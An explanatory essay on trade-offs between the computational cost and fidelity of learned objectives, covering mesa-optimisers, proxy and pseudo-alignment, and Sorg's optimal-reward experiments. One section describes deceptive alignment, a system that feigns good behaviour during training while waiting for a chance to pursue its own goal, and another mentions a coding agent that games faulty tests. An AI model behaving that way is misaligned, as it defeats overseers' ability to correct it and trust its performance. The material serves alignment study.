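# Trade-offs between computational cost and fidelity of learned objectives to a base objective

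## What is a learned objective, and what does it cost to have one?

Machine learning produces software by search, so programmers don't write the system's rules by hand. They choose a numerical score, called the base objective, and a procedure, called the base optimiser, that adjusts the system's parameters to improve the score. The base objective can be a loss to minimise, a reward to accumulate or, in natural selection, reproductive fitness. In present-day AI, the base optimiser is nearly always some form of gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score.

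A system that comes out of this process may itself conduct a search. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and picks the most promising one is optimising something while it runs, whoever or whatever built it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, reserve the word "optimiser" for systems that search internally, through outputs or plans or policies, for those that score well on an objective represented inside them. Behaviour alone does not qualify. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but no search goes on inside the cap; the person who designed it did the searching. When training yields a system that does search, they call it a mesa-optimiser and its goal a mesa-objective. Plainer names are learned optimiser and learned objective. (Whether today's neural networks contain anything so definite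 is a matter of dispute.)

Human evolution is the usual example of a mismatch between a learned objective and the base objective. Evolution favours organisms that leave descendants. Plants mostly carry out responses that selection fixed in advance, but humans make plans, and they plan for food, comfort or company far more often than for passing on their genes. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as a loose analogy that would fail under close examination, but it does show that such a mismatch can happen.

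### What training can see

Programmers choose the base objective, but nobody writes the learned one. Hubinger and colleagues express the relation between the two in a pair of equations:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_learned(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the system's parameters, π_θ for its policy (the rule by which it turns situations into actions) and E for an average over the training situations. In the lower line, the system with given parameters adopts whichever policy does best by its own learned objective. In the upper line, the base optimiser keeps the parameters whose policy scores highest on the base objective. O_learned does not appear in the upper line. It affects the outcome only through the behaviour it produces, so two learned objectives that produce the same behaviour in training earn the same score. In the words of *Deep Learning for Physicists*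 (2026), the two objectives "only have to agree on the training data".

The lower line assumes that the system finds the best possible policy for its objective, which no system with limited computation can do on a hard problem. Without that assumption, how much computation it takes to pursue an objective matters.

A toy case from the 2019 paper shows how training may fail to reveal which objective a system has learned. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective rewards light. One candidate system aims to maximise light, and another aims to maximise button presses. Both press the button as often as they can, so training does not favour either. Reward arrives when the lamp lights, not when the button is pressed, so someone who studied the timing could work out that the lamp is what counts. A base optimiser that ranks systems by their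 output cannot use that information, because the two outputs are identical. More training of the same kind would not help, but a situation in which the two objectives call for different behaviour would. For example, if the button were disconnected, the press-maximiser would keep pressing it even though the lamp stayed off.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the learned objective matches the base objective, including in situations that did not occur in training. A system is robustly aligned if the two objectives agree everywhere, and pseudo-aligned if they agree in training but differ somewhere else. Suppose every door in an agent's training mazes is red, and the base objective rewards reaching a door. The agent may learn to head for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red clutter, an agent that learned to head for red things will navigate competently to the clutter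 instead of a door.

Proxy alignment is one of three forms of pseudo-alignment that Hubinger and colleagues describe. The system pursues a quantity that correlates with the base objective in training but differs from it. Their example is a cleaning robot whose objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It cleans well until it finds a way to scatter the dust again, and then it scatters and sweeps without end. Proxy alignment requires only a common cause, something the system can bring about in training that raises both the proxy and the base objective.

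In suboptimality alignment, the system has the wrong objective but behaves well because of a defect in its reasoning or knowledge. For example, a cleaning robot might aim to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence and mistakenly represent the dirt it removes as destroyed. Training favours this robot because of its mistake. If its world model (the part of the system that represents how things work) later improves, the robot stops cleaning, so an increase in competence ends the good behaviour.

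In approximate alignment, the learned objective and the base objective are nearly the same function, and they differ because the system has to represent the objective internally. To give an example that is not from Hubinger and colleagues, suppose the base objective scores a room on hundreds of details, such as which surfaces scratch and which scraps of paper are rubbish, but a cleaning robot's network can represent only a rough version of it. The robot then cleans by the rough version, even if nothing else has gone wrong. No choice of training situations can remove this error, because the network cannot express the accurate objective. A larger network reduces the error, but Hubinger and colleagues suspect that it also makes training more likely to produce a learned optimiser.

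Fidelity measures how closely the learned objective matches the base objective, whether or not the base objective is a good one. If a robot's score comes from a camera that cannot see under the sofa, a perfectly faithful robot leaves the dust there. The gap between the base objective and what its programmers intend is usually called the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the base and learned objectives is called the inner alignment problem. When the base objective is bad, a close match to it may be undesirable, because it can lead the agent away from what its programmers intend. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris consider a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests, some of which are wrong. An agent that does what its developers intended will score lower than one that tries to pass every test.

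### Three kinds of cost

Two of the costs, description length and runtime cost, are easy to confuse. Description length is the number of bits or parameters needed to specify an objective or an algorithm, and runtime cost is the computation a system uses each time it acts. Reducing one often increases the other. Another example from the 2019 paper is a system that must get through one long, complicated maze. It could store every turn, which takes a long description but almost no computation when it acts, or it could store a general path-finding algorithm, which has a short description but must search afresh on every run. Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, explained in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that a neural network stores the description in its weights, the parameters that training sets, while the runtime computation uses activations, the intermediate values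 that the network computes anew for each input.

The standard theoretical measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, which Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) define in *Algorithmic Information Theory* as the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given object and then halts. Ten thousand 1s in a row have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. The record of ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about ten thousand bits, because no program much shorter than the record will print it. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so practical work relies on approximations such as the size of a compressed file.

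The measure also depends on the programming language, but only by a bounded amount. If K₁ and K₂ are the complexities in two general-purpose languages, then |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C for every object x. The constant C reflects the length of a program that translates one language into the other, and it does not grow with x. Bédard (2025) therefore describes the measure as universal in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. However, the guarantee is weak for short objects because C can be arbitrarily large in practice, as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out. If "fill the dust bag" takes forty bits in one language and sixty in another, while "keep the floor clean" takes sixty and forty, then which objective is simpler depends on the language. For a neural network, the architecture and training procedure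 play the role of the language, so a claim that one learned objective is simpler than another always applies to a particular kind of learner.

An objective can be short and take little computation to pursue, yet still be hard for training to find. Gradient descent moves in small steps that each have to improve the score, at least roughly, so it can miss an excellent system if all the neighbouring systems are poor. Hubinger and colleagues call this difficulty reachability, and they connect it to fidelity through the order in which the parts of a system develop. Training adjusts each parameter according to what helps given the rest of the system as it stands. A component that is useful only in combination with others therefore doesn't improve the score until those others exist, and components with few dependencies tend to develop first. To pursue a proxy, a system needs a model of how its actions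 affect the proxy. To pursue the base objective, it may need that same model plus another of how the proxy relates to the base objective, and the second is useless without the first. Hubinger and colleagues infer that learned optimisers would tend to become competent at proxies first and robustly aligned later, if at all. They call the argument informal, and it depends on the computation dividing neatly into these two models.

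Reachability matters more if the route training takes affects which solution it finds. Hubinger's talk cites evidence both ways. Copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalised quite differently, which suggests that the route matters. Evidence that it matters less comes from networks trained on arithmetic tasks, which can settle on the exact algorithm after a long period without progress. Other work indicates that gradient descent arrives at a given solution about as often as random draws of the parameters would, counting only draws that perform well. If the route matters little, description length and the computation needed at runtime mostly determine which solution training finds. Hubinger leaned slightly towards that view in 2022 but considered both plausible.

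### Three designs compared

Three designs illustrate these costs, and all three could in principle score equally well in training. One pursues stored proxies, one pursues the base objective itself, and one pursues a simple unrelated goal while working out at runtime what training rewards. Hubinger simplifies the comparison by treating a system as a world model, a search procedure and an objective. He assumes the first two are much the same in every design, since any system needs them to do well on hard tasks. Real networks may well not divide up this way, but if they do, the differences in description length come from the objective.

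A system with stored proxies needs the least computation to run. A cleaning robot might pursue visible dust, a charged battery and a clear path without having to derive any of these goals from the base objective, because training has already instilled them. If the argument about dependencies is right, such a system is also the easiest for training to reach. Its description length depends on how many proxies it needs. A single proxy can be very short, but a large collection, each with the circumstances in which it applies, may take more parameters than one general goal. Mallen and Shlegeris, who call such a mixture a kludge, point out that it does worse when training introduces a new kind of task for which it has no proxy yet. The system is also less faithful to the base objective in situations where a proxy diverges from it.

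A system that pursues the base objective itself is faithful to it, but needs a longer description and more computation at runtime. It has to store the whole objective, however complicated, and infer in each situation which intermediate steps serve it. A variant stores less because its objective is a pointer to a concept that the world model already contains. Hubinger compares this to a duckling, which has no inborn picture of its mother and follows the first thing it sees, and notes that the first thing it sees is sometimes a human. Specifying the pointer well enough to pick out the right concept also takes bits. Training reaches either version only through a long run of corrections, each of which improves the score less than the one before.

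The remaining design has a simple goal with no connection to the base objective, such as accumulating gold coins over the long run. It scores well because it knows enough about its situation to infer what training rewards, and to infer that a poor score would lead training to alter it, after which it might no longer pursue coins. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It requires a goal that extends past the next parameter update, some model of the selection that the system is under, and an expectation that the selection will eventually end. The system behaves well only as long as it expects that training can still change it. This design keeps the description length low because the stored goal stays equally short however complicated the base objective becomes, and the system recovers the details from its world model or its surroundings on each run. It needs more computation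 at runtime, however, to reason about training and watch for a moment when compliance no longer serves its goal. Hubinger argues that gradient descent could reach this design in a short step, by stretching a proxy that the system already has into a long-term goal, but only once the system has learned how its own training works.

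## Why can a proxy be cheaper to pursue than the goal it stands for?

Suppose the base objective scores a cleaning robot on how clean a house is at the end of each month. A robot that pursues this objective directly may have to infer that crumbs attract ants, or that a flat battery will leave the kitchen dirty the next day, before it can plan to remove crumbs or recharge. A robot whose goals are to remove crumbs and stay charged can start planning without making those inferences.

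Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of saving pre-computation. Inferring that crumbs attract ants takes computation, and mistakes in the inference can leave the system with a worse score than one that never attempted it. Training can make the inference unnecessary. If crumbs do attract ants, a goal of removing crumbs raises the score, so gradient descent favours that goal. The robot's goals then reflect the causal link even though the robot never inferred it. The training happens once, and at every later decision the robot can use the computation it saves to make better plans.

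This works only if the causal link between the proxy and the base objective is fairly stable. If crumbs attracted ants one month and repelled them the next, a fixed goal of removing crumbs would often do harm, and the robot would have to find out which effect crumbs were currently having. But the link can be imperfect. A robot that removes every crumb wastes some effort on crumbs that no ant would have found, but it may still clean better because it has more computation left for planning its route.

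Hubinger and colleagues also expect complex training environments to favour proxies, because a proxy can save more inference there and more quantities could serve as proxies. But complexity may also make proxies less useful, since a varied environment is likely to contain more situations in which a given proxy stops tracking the goal.

An economic model in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) shows why facts that change slowly are worth storing as a goal. In the model, an animal chooses which foods to look for and where. If the chance of finding each food in each place stayed the same for long enough, natural selection could fix the whole routine in advance. When those chances change too quickly for that, the animal has to observe them for itself and work out where to look. What each food contributes to reproduction changes much more slowly, so selection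 can build that into the animal's preferences as a taste for a varied diet.

### Food, pain and descendants

Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to illustrate both this reduction in computation and the mismatch between objectives. Food, company and mates are fairly easy to pursue, and pursuing them went along with survival and reproduction in the environment where humans evolved. People who cared only about spreading their genes would need some concept of a gene, and would have to infer that eating, cooperating and avoiding injury help them spread their genes. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child with this goal deciding whether to avoid stubbing its toe. The child would have to realise that the injury would slightly reduce its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

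Adults would find such inferences hard too. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) cites an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and the odds depend on age, health and other traits. Someone who valued only descendants would need some grasp of these odds to know how much effort an encounter was worth, but sexual desire motivates even people who know nothing about the odds.

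Some people are born without one of these proxies, pain. According to *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl*, a medical case report, children who cannot feel pain accumulate fractures, burns and bites to their own tongues and fingers, and these injuries help shorten their lives. Intelligence does not fully make up for the loss. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients* describes five people with a form of the condition who all had normal intellect but could not tell when food was too hot. These cases show how much people rely on pain, but they don't isolate how much computation inference takes, because a person without pain lacks both the warning of harm and the motive to avoid it.

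A proxy can also reduce how much an individual has to learn, separately from any computation it saves at runtime. Robson and Robalino ask why people don't simply value offspring and learn from experience which choices produce them, and answer that nobody has enough offspring to learn from. Suppose option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has the reverse odds. An individual who tries each option once and commits to the one that yielded more, tossing a coin after a tie, will choose B a third of the time. An individual born with a preference for A never makes that mistake, because the preference reflects the experience of many ancestors.

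Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its staff make millions or billions of decisions and receive a single bit of information about all of them. Branwen describes many systems as having a slow outer process that selects on the outcome that matters and a fast inner process that learns from a more frequent but possibly misleading signal.

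Maass, Janzen and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Afferent Architectures*, built an artificial version of this arrangement. Their agent acts in a simulated body that accumulates damage over decades, but the agent cannot observe the damage directly. An outer evolutionary search designs sensors that produce a pain-like warning signal between 0 and 1. In an inner loop, the agent learns by reinforcement, observing the signal and losing reward whenever it rises. The search keeps the sensor designs whose trained agents perform their task well with little total damage. With evolved sensors, the agents adapted their behaviour as the body aged and took 23% fewer high-risk actions. The agents also lost reward for the damage itself, so the proxy only supplemented the real objective. The experiment supports the idea that an outer process can find useful proxies, but it measured more efficient learning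 and did not establish how much computation a trained agent saves when it acts.

### Two illustrations

Pursuing a proxy can greatly reduce an agent's computation at runtime if the proxy is visible sooner than the goal. Suppose an agent has four possible actions at each step and plans by checking every sequence of actions up to the point where it can see a result. If its goal is visible only 12 steps ahead, it has to check 4¹² = 16,777,216 sequences. If a proxy is visible 3 steps ahead, it has to check only 4³ = 64. The agent has to search again when it reaches the proxy, but four of these searches cover the same 12 steps and check only 256 sequences in total. This assumes that there is a useful proxy at each stage and that the agent checks every sequence, whereas real planners skip branches that look unpromising.

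A second invented example weighs the saving against the loss of fidelity. An agent has a computing budget C for each decision. If it spends an amount c on planning, the quality of its plan is q(c) = 1 − exp(−c), which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. An agent that pursues the base objective must first spend k = 1 on inferring what serves that objective, and it plans with the remainder. An agent that pursues a proxy can plan with the whole budget. Its proxy is imperfect, however, so it earns only a = 0.9 of what a plan of the same quality would earn if it aimed at the base objective. The proxy gives the higher score when

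a · q(C) > q(C − k)

With a budget of 2, the proxy agent scores 0.78 and the faithful agent scores 0.63. With a budget of 10, the proxy agent scores 0.90 and the faithful agent scores 0.9999. They tie when the budget C is about 2.9. Above that, the faithful agent has enough budget for both the inference and a good plan, while the proxy agent still loses a tenth of its score to the flaw in its proxy.

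In the same formula, a more complex inference widens the range of budgets over which the proxy does better. If the inference takes 3 units of computation instead of 1, the tie moves up to a budget of about 5.3. Training that penalises computation at runtime would act like a smaller budget, and so could also favour the proxy. The exact figures depend on the curve chosen for q. If the quality of a plan rose in proportion to the computation used to make it, the proxy in the original example would keep its lead up to a budget of 10. Experiments with bounded agents give better evidence about where real learners fall in this range.

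In this example, the base optimiser scores systems only on the base objective, but at small compute budgets it still selects the agent that pursues the proxy. The faithful agent has the right goal but pursues it badly enough to score lower.

### Could the system store its conclusions elsewhere?

The second example assumes that the faithful agent repeats its inference at every decision, but an agent with a memory might not need to. Once it has worked out that crumbs attract ants, it can remember the conclusion and use its whole budget for planning from then on. With a budget of 2, such an agent scores 0.63 on its first decision and 0.86 on each later one, provided that looking up the conclusion takes no computation. Its average over the first three decisions is 0.79, slightly above the proxy's 0.78, and the lead grows with each further decision that reuses the conclusion.

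Caching of this kind has limits. A network that keeps nothing between runs has to infer everything again each time. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a network that can save intermediate results has more time to complete a long computation. A remembered conclusion also helps only if similar situations recur, and in a very diverse environment many of them won't. The agent also has to survive long enough to draw the conclusion. The medical report *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the injuries. She later scraped her feet, bit her tongue until it ulcerated and broke a bone in her foot. By the age of five she no longer bit her fingers, because other people had taught her and reasoned with her. A remembered rule had partly replaced the missing proxy, pain, but only after several injuries.

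Training could avoid this delay by storing the conclusion in the system's world model from the start. The robot would then have a clean house as its goal and a built-in belief that crumbs attract ants. In the search example, an agent that pursues the distant goal could store an estimate of how likely each position three steps ahead is to lead to that goal. It too would check only 64 sequences, so the stored knowledge reduces the search without a change of goal. The pre-computation argument therefore gives a good reason for training to store conclusions, but not to store them as goals.

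In Rayo and Robson's economic model (*Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, 2012), a utility function consisting of offspring alone would be optimal if individuals knew everything relevant that evolutionary history had established. For individuals who lack some of that knowledge, the best utility function adds a separate term for actions such as eating.

Samuelson and Swinkels work out how large such a term should be. Their agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat, and afterwards it either succeeds (by surviving to reproduce, say) or fails. It values success at 1 and may also place a value y on the act of accepting. Write Δ for the true difference that accepting makes to the probability of success, and δ for the agent's estimate of that difference. The agent accepts when y + δ is above zero, and the best value of y satisfies

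E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The agent should therefore be indifferent exactly when accepting makes no difference on average. If its estimates are already right at that point, the best y is zero, and valuing the act for its own sake can only make its choices worse. A taste for an act makes up for what the agent fails to understand about it, so even a very valuable act may need no taste if the agent already understands its value. Samuelson and Swinkels observe that people who like sex and know that courtship leads to it don't need to enjoy courtship as well.

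In one of their examples, the agent knows its chance of success if it accepts, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its chance if it rejects is always one third, but the agent doesn't know this and relies on an uninformative signal. The best value of y, the extra value the agent places on accepting, is then 1/3. An agent that values only success succeeds 50% of the time, and one that also values accepting succeeds about 52.5% of the time. An agent that knew the true odds would succeed 55.6% of the time. Valuing accepting recovers less than half of what the agent loses through ignorance, so supplying the knowledge would work better if selection could do that.

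Samuelson and Swinkels argue that natural selection usually can't build in the knowledge an agent would need to pursue the goal directly. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can adjust that liking without anyone knowing why carrots are good for them. To build in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body, selection would have to search by trial and error through a far larger space of possible brains. This argument concerns what the base optimiser can reach, and it may apply less to gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters behind a network's knowledge in the same way as those behind its goals. Many networks also learn a great deal about cause and effect because it helps them predict their training data.

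There is evidence that humans, at least, evolved to value some things that helped them reproduce as goals in themselves. Rayo and Robson point to the fall in fertility that accompanied rising incomes. If people valued food and comfort only as means to having children, they would probably have used the extra money to raise more children.

In an artificial system, it may be hard to say whether a stored conclusion is a goal or a belief. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith suggests that a network's behaviour might come from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that does not separate neatly into goals and beliefs. He gives the example of a bond trader who has absorbed the right rules of thumb and often does better than a colleague who reasons through every trade. The same rules would work badly in a different market, such as cryptocurrency. While the trader stays in bonds, it makes little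 difference whether the rules are beliefs about how to make money or tastes for certain kinds of trade. After a move to cryptocurrency, losses would give the trader a reason to drop the rules if they were beliefs, but not if the trader had come to value those kinds of trade for their own sake.

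## How much does an agent with limited computation gain from a goal that is not its designer's?

The formula that weighed the computation a proxy saves against its inaccuracy used an invented curve, but researchers based mainly at the University of Michigan measured this trade-off in working agents. They took an agent with a known limit, such as a short planning horizon, and searched for the goal that made it score highest on its designer's objective. The best goal often differed from the designer's own.

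They call this search the optimal reward problem. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, posed it for animals that evolution has shaped. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, his doctoral thesis, posed it for an engineer who builds a single agent. In Sorg's version, the best internal reward is

R* = argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[U(h)], with h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩

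Here G(R) is an agent built to maximise the reward R. When it acts in the environment M, it produces a history h, the full record of what it observed and did. U is the designer's score for that history, E is an average over possible histories, and 𝓡 is the set of rewards the designer considers. Like a learned objective, the internal reward R affects the score only through the agent's behaviour. Unlike Hubinger and colleagues' equations, Sorg's formula does not assume that the agent finds the best possible policy. The agent's behaviour depends on how well it can plan and learn, so its limits help determine which reward is best.

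If 𝓡 contains the designer's own reward, R* can never score lower than that reward, because the search could have returned it. All of Sorg's experiments meet this condition. The researchers acted as the base optimiser by simulating agents with many different rewards and keeping the best. We also know what these agents pursue, because the reward is written into their code.

### Six agents

A designer can change an agent's reward, but can also change the rest of the agent, such as how far ahead it plans. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, combined these choices to define six agents:

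| | Settings fixed in advance | Best settings the designer can afford | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the designer's reward | A | B | C |
| Pursues the best internal reward | D | E | F |

Most of the ranking follows from the definitions, because searching a larger set cannot make the best result worse. Ranked by the designer's score, A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E. According to Sorg's thesis, C and F also score the same. An agent with no limits can follow any rule for turning its history into actions, so the best unlimited agent that pursues the designer's reward already behaves as well as possible.

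The definitions do not determine whether B < E, that is, whether the best agent within the computational limit does better when its reward may differ from the designer's. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that it does for many environments and many kinds of limit. Finding B and E exactly is intractable, so their experiments compare A with an approximation of D by running the same agent once with the designer's reward and once with a tuned one. This may overstate the gain from changing the reward, since better agent settings might have produced part of it under the designer's reward.

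### Limited planning depth

The first of their five experiments puts a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm and 0 otherwise. The bird sees the whole grid, learns from experience where each action leads, and plans d steps ahead by calculating

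Q_d(s, a) = Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q_{d−1}(s′, a′)]

with Q₀ = 0. The value of an action a in a situation s is the reward it brings plus the value of the best action after that, averaged over the situations s′ that might follow. T is the bird's estimate of how likely each of these is, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less.

From some positions, the bird needs to look 8 steps ahead to foresee eating a worm. A bird that looks only 3 steps ahead from there values every plan at zero and moves at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore allowed the internal reward to include a second term, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The term is 0 if that was one step ago and 0.9 if it was ten. With a positive weight on this term, the bird explores the grid systematically until a worm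 comes within its planning range, without having to work out that exploring leads to worms.

The researchers tuned the two weights separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9, then ran each agent for 200,000 steps in each of 200 trials. At depth 0 the internal reward made no difference, because an agent that doesn't plan ignores its reward. It also made no difference from depth 8 upwards, because the designer's reward already led to optimal behaviour. The gain was large at the depths in between. At some depths, the bird with the tuned reward did at least as well as a bird that pursued the designer's reward and planned two steps deeper.

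### Missing memory and faulty models

In the second experiment, the bird can plan as far ahead as it likes but cannot see a worm until it reaches the worm's square. It also treats its current observation as all there is to know, so it can't consider which corridors it has already checked. With the designer's reward, it tends to get stuck exploring the same place because its model predicts food where it has found food before. It averaged 0.0000086 worms per step, or fewer than two in 200,000 steps, while random movement averaged 0.0060. With the best internal reward, the bird averaged 0.0745, or about one worm every 13 steps.

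The best reward put a weight of 0.989 on recency and 0.147 on eating. Sorg explains that the recency term had to both encourage exploration and outweigh the model's false predictions of food.

However, this comparison changes more than the goal. To compute the recency term, the system has to store when the bird last took each action in each situation, and the bird with the designer's reward has no such record. Sorg acknowledges that his thesis ignores the resources needed to compute the reward, which could include a lot of memory. An unlimited agent that pursued the designer's reward and kept track of the places it had checked averaged 0.1153 worms per step. As in Samuelson and Swinkels' model, changing the goal recovered part of what the agent lost through ignorance, but less than giving it the missing knowledge did.

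The third and fourth experiments use agents whose model is wrong about one part of the environment. In the Dark Room, the bird's location sensor can't tell apart two squares in the middle of the grid. A bird with the designer's reward keeps entering the room and leaving on the side it came in, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. In the Windy environment, a fan blows the bird away from the worm, and 95% of the moves it attempts on the fan's square fail. In the bird's model, the worm's position has no effect on the bird's movement, so the bird tries to push through. In both environments, the bird would do better to take the long way round.

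Here the internal reward could include a penalty for visiting places where the model makes errors. Every move in these environments has at least a 10% chance of failing, and these chance failures should not count as model errors, so the researchers used a running average in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. For a correct model the average stays near zero even when outcomes are noisy, so the penalty applies mainly where the model is wrong. They also added a small bonus for unfamiliar actions, because every model is poor at first and a bird that avoided everything it predicted badly would never learn.

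The table gives the average number of worms per step:

| Reward the agent pursues | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Internal reward tuned in the Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Internal reward tuned in Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded version of the two tuned rewards | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the obstacle | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

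The tuned rewards worked almost as well when the researchers swapped them between environments. The Dark Room reward scored 3% lower in Windy than the reward tuned there. This is probably because both rewards penalise the failure of the agent's own model, which was of the same kind in both environments, and neither refers to dark rooms or fans. Sorg and colleagues call the result small and preliminary.

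### Limited time to learn

The fifth experiment uses Acrobot, a standard test problem that the researchers did not design. An agent applies torque at the middle joint of a hanging two-part arm to swing its tip above a line. The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action and corrects the estimates through experience. To limit the number of estimates, the agent divides each joint angle and velocity into k ranges. The designer's objective is for the agent to swing the tip above the line 50 times in as few steps as possible, so learning speed matters.

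The best internal reward was approximately the height of the tip minus 0.1 at each step. Height is a proxy that the agent can always observe, whereas success comes only at the end of a swing. This reward helped at every resolution tested except the coarsest, k = 2, where the estimates were too crude for it to help. From many starting resolutions, changing the reward could improve performance more than increasing the resolution further, which partly addresses the concern that better settings might have produced the same gain.

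In another of Sorg's experiments, the best reward for a short-lived agent reversed its designer's preferences. A Q-learning agent in a 6 × 6 grid can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or fish, worth 1 each. To get a fish, it has to carry a worm around several barriers without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward for each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For a fair comparison, he also tuned a constant added to the designer's reward. The constant leaves the designer's preferences unchanged but affects how the agent explores.

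Even with that adjustment, agents that pursued the designer's reward switched to fishing only when their lives lasted about 40,000 steps. Agents with the best internal rewards switched at 26,000. In lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, an agent had time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it, so the best reward strongly favored eating worms and heavily penalized eating fish. In longer lives, the best reward strongly favored fish, and a heavy penalty for eating worms kept the agent from eating its bait.

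Singh and colleagues studied short lives from an evolutionary point of view. Their agents live in a grid with two boxes, in any two of its four corners. A closed box can contain prey, and the agent must open the box and eat on the next step, before the prey escapes. Fitness is the number of meals in a lifetime. They tried 54,000 reward functions and averaged the fitness each produced over many lives, with the boxes in different corners. Evolution similarly selects preferences that work across the varied conditions in which individuals grow up.

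In one version of the experiment, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function still favoured opening boxes, giving a hungry agent −0.01 when a box had just come open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life learning where the boxes were and how to run between them, so it was ready when food appeared. An agent whose reward depended only on eating mostly waited beside one box. Given a long enough life in an unchanging environment, a reward for eating alone would eventually have led to the best behaviour, so the gain came from the limit on the agent's time. With some other rewards found in the search, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat.

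The same paper reports the hidden-worm problem in evolutionary terms. In a life of 10,000 steps, the agent with the best reward ate about 409 worms, a random agent ate 61, and an agent rewarded only for eating ate about one. The grid and the best weights are the same as in the 2010 experiment, so this is not independent evidence.

### Where the gain is largest

Sorg and colleagues suggest that the pattern in their planning-depth results might also hold for other limits and environments. The gain from an internal reward would be largest at some intermediate limit and would fall to zero as the agent approaches either no limits or complete incapacity. This remains a conjecture supported by small experiments.

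Part of the pattern follows from logic. A better reward doesn't help an agent that can't act on it, or one with unlimited computation. The search never has to accept a reward worse than the designer's, so the gain is never negative. If there is any gain, it must be largest between these extremes. The invented formula for a computing budget gives the same shape if the designer may choose whichever goal scores higher. The proxy's advantage is zero with no budget, peaks at 0.57 with a budget of 1, where the faithful agent has used its whole budget for inference, and disappears at a budget of about 2.9. The experiments were needed to show that the gain between the extremes can be large and to find how much computation removes it.

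Whether extra computation removes the gain depends on which limit it relaxes. In the foraging grid with visible worms, looking 8 steps ahead was enough to remove the gain entirely. But the birds in the hidden-worm and Dark Room experiments already had unlimited planning depth, and they still gained a great deal from a different goal because their memory or their model was inadequate. An agent that is very capable in most respects can still do better with a goal other than its designer's because of one remaining weakness.

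### The cost of the search, and larger agents

Finding a good internal reward takes computation that the agent could have used for planning. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) includes this computation in its comparison. An outer learner adjusts the reward while the agent acts, and a single limit on time per decision covers both the learning and the planning. In a small foraging grid, with planning depths from 3 to 11, learning a reward worked better when the limit was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. Above that, it was better to use all the time for planning with the designer's reward, which led to optimal behaviour at depth 11.

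This is a more demanding test than a learned objective has to pass, because training pays for the search in advance.

Bratman and colleagues found a similar crossover with a planner that samples possible futures instead of checking all of them. In a larger foraging grid, the crossover came at about 8 milliseconds per decision when agents started with an accurate model. When agents had to learn the model, those that also learned a reward stayed ahead over the whole range tested, partly because the reward made them explore and so learn the model faster. The researchers also tested the board game Othello, which has roughly 10²⁸ positions, using an internal reward that gave a weight to each square. Learning the reward nearly doubled the time per decision with the deepest planning tested. But at equal computing time, the agents that learned a reward still scored higher against a fixed opponent.

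A related result applies to language models trained to give answers that a reward model scores highly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the scores over the answers the language model is likely to give at the start of training. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Training is therefore slow with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, and it can be faster with a much less accurate one.

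Razin and colleagues also proved that different language models can need different reward models, which fits Sorg's finding that the best reward depends on the agent. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy reward sometimes produced better results than the true reward. But the limit here is how fast the model learns, not how much it can compute when it acts. The reward is only a training signal, and the theorems do not establish that the trained model pursues it.

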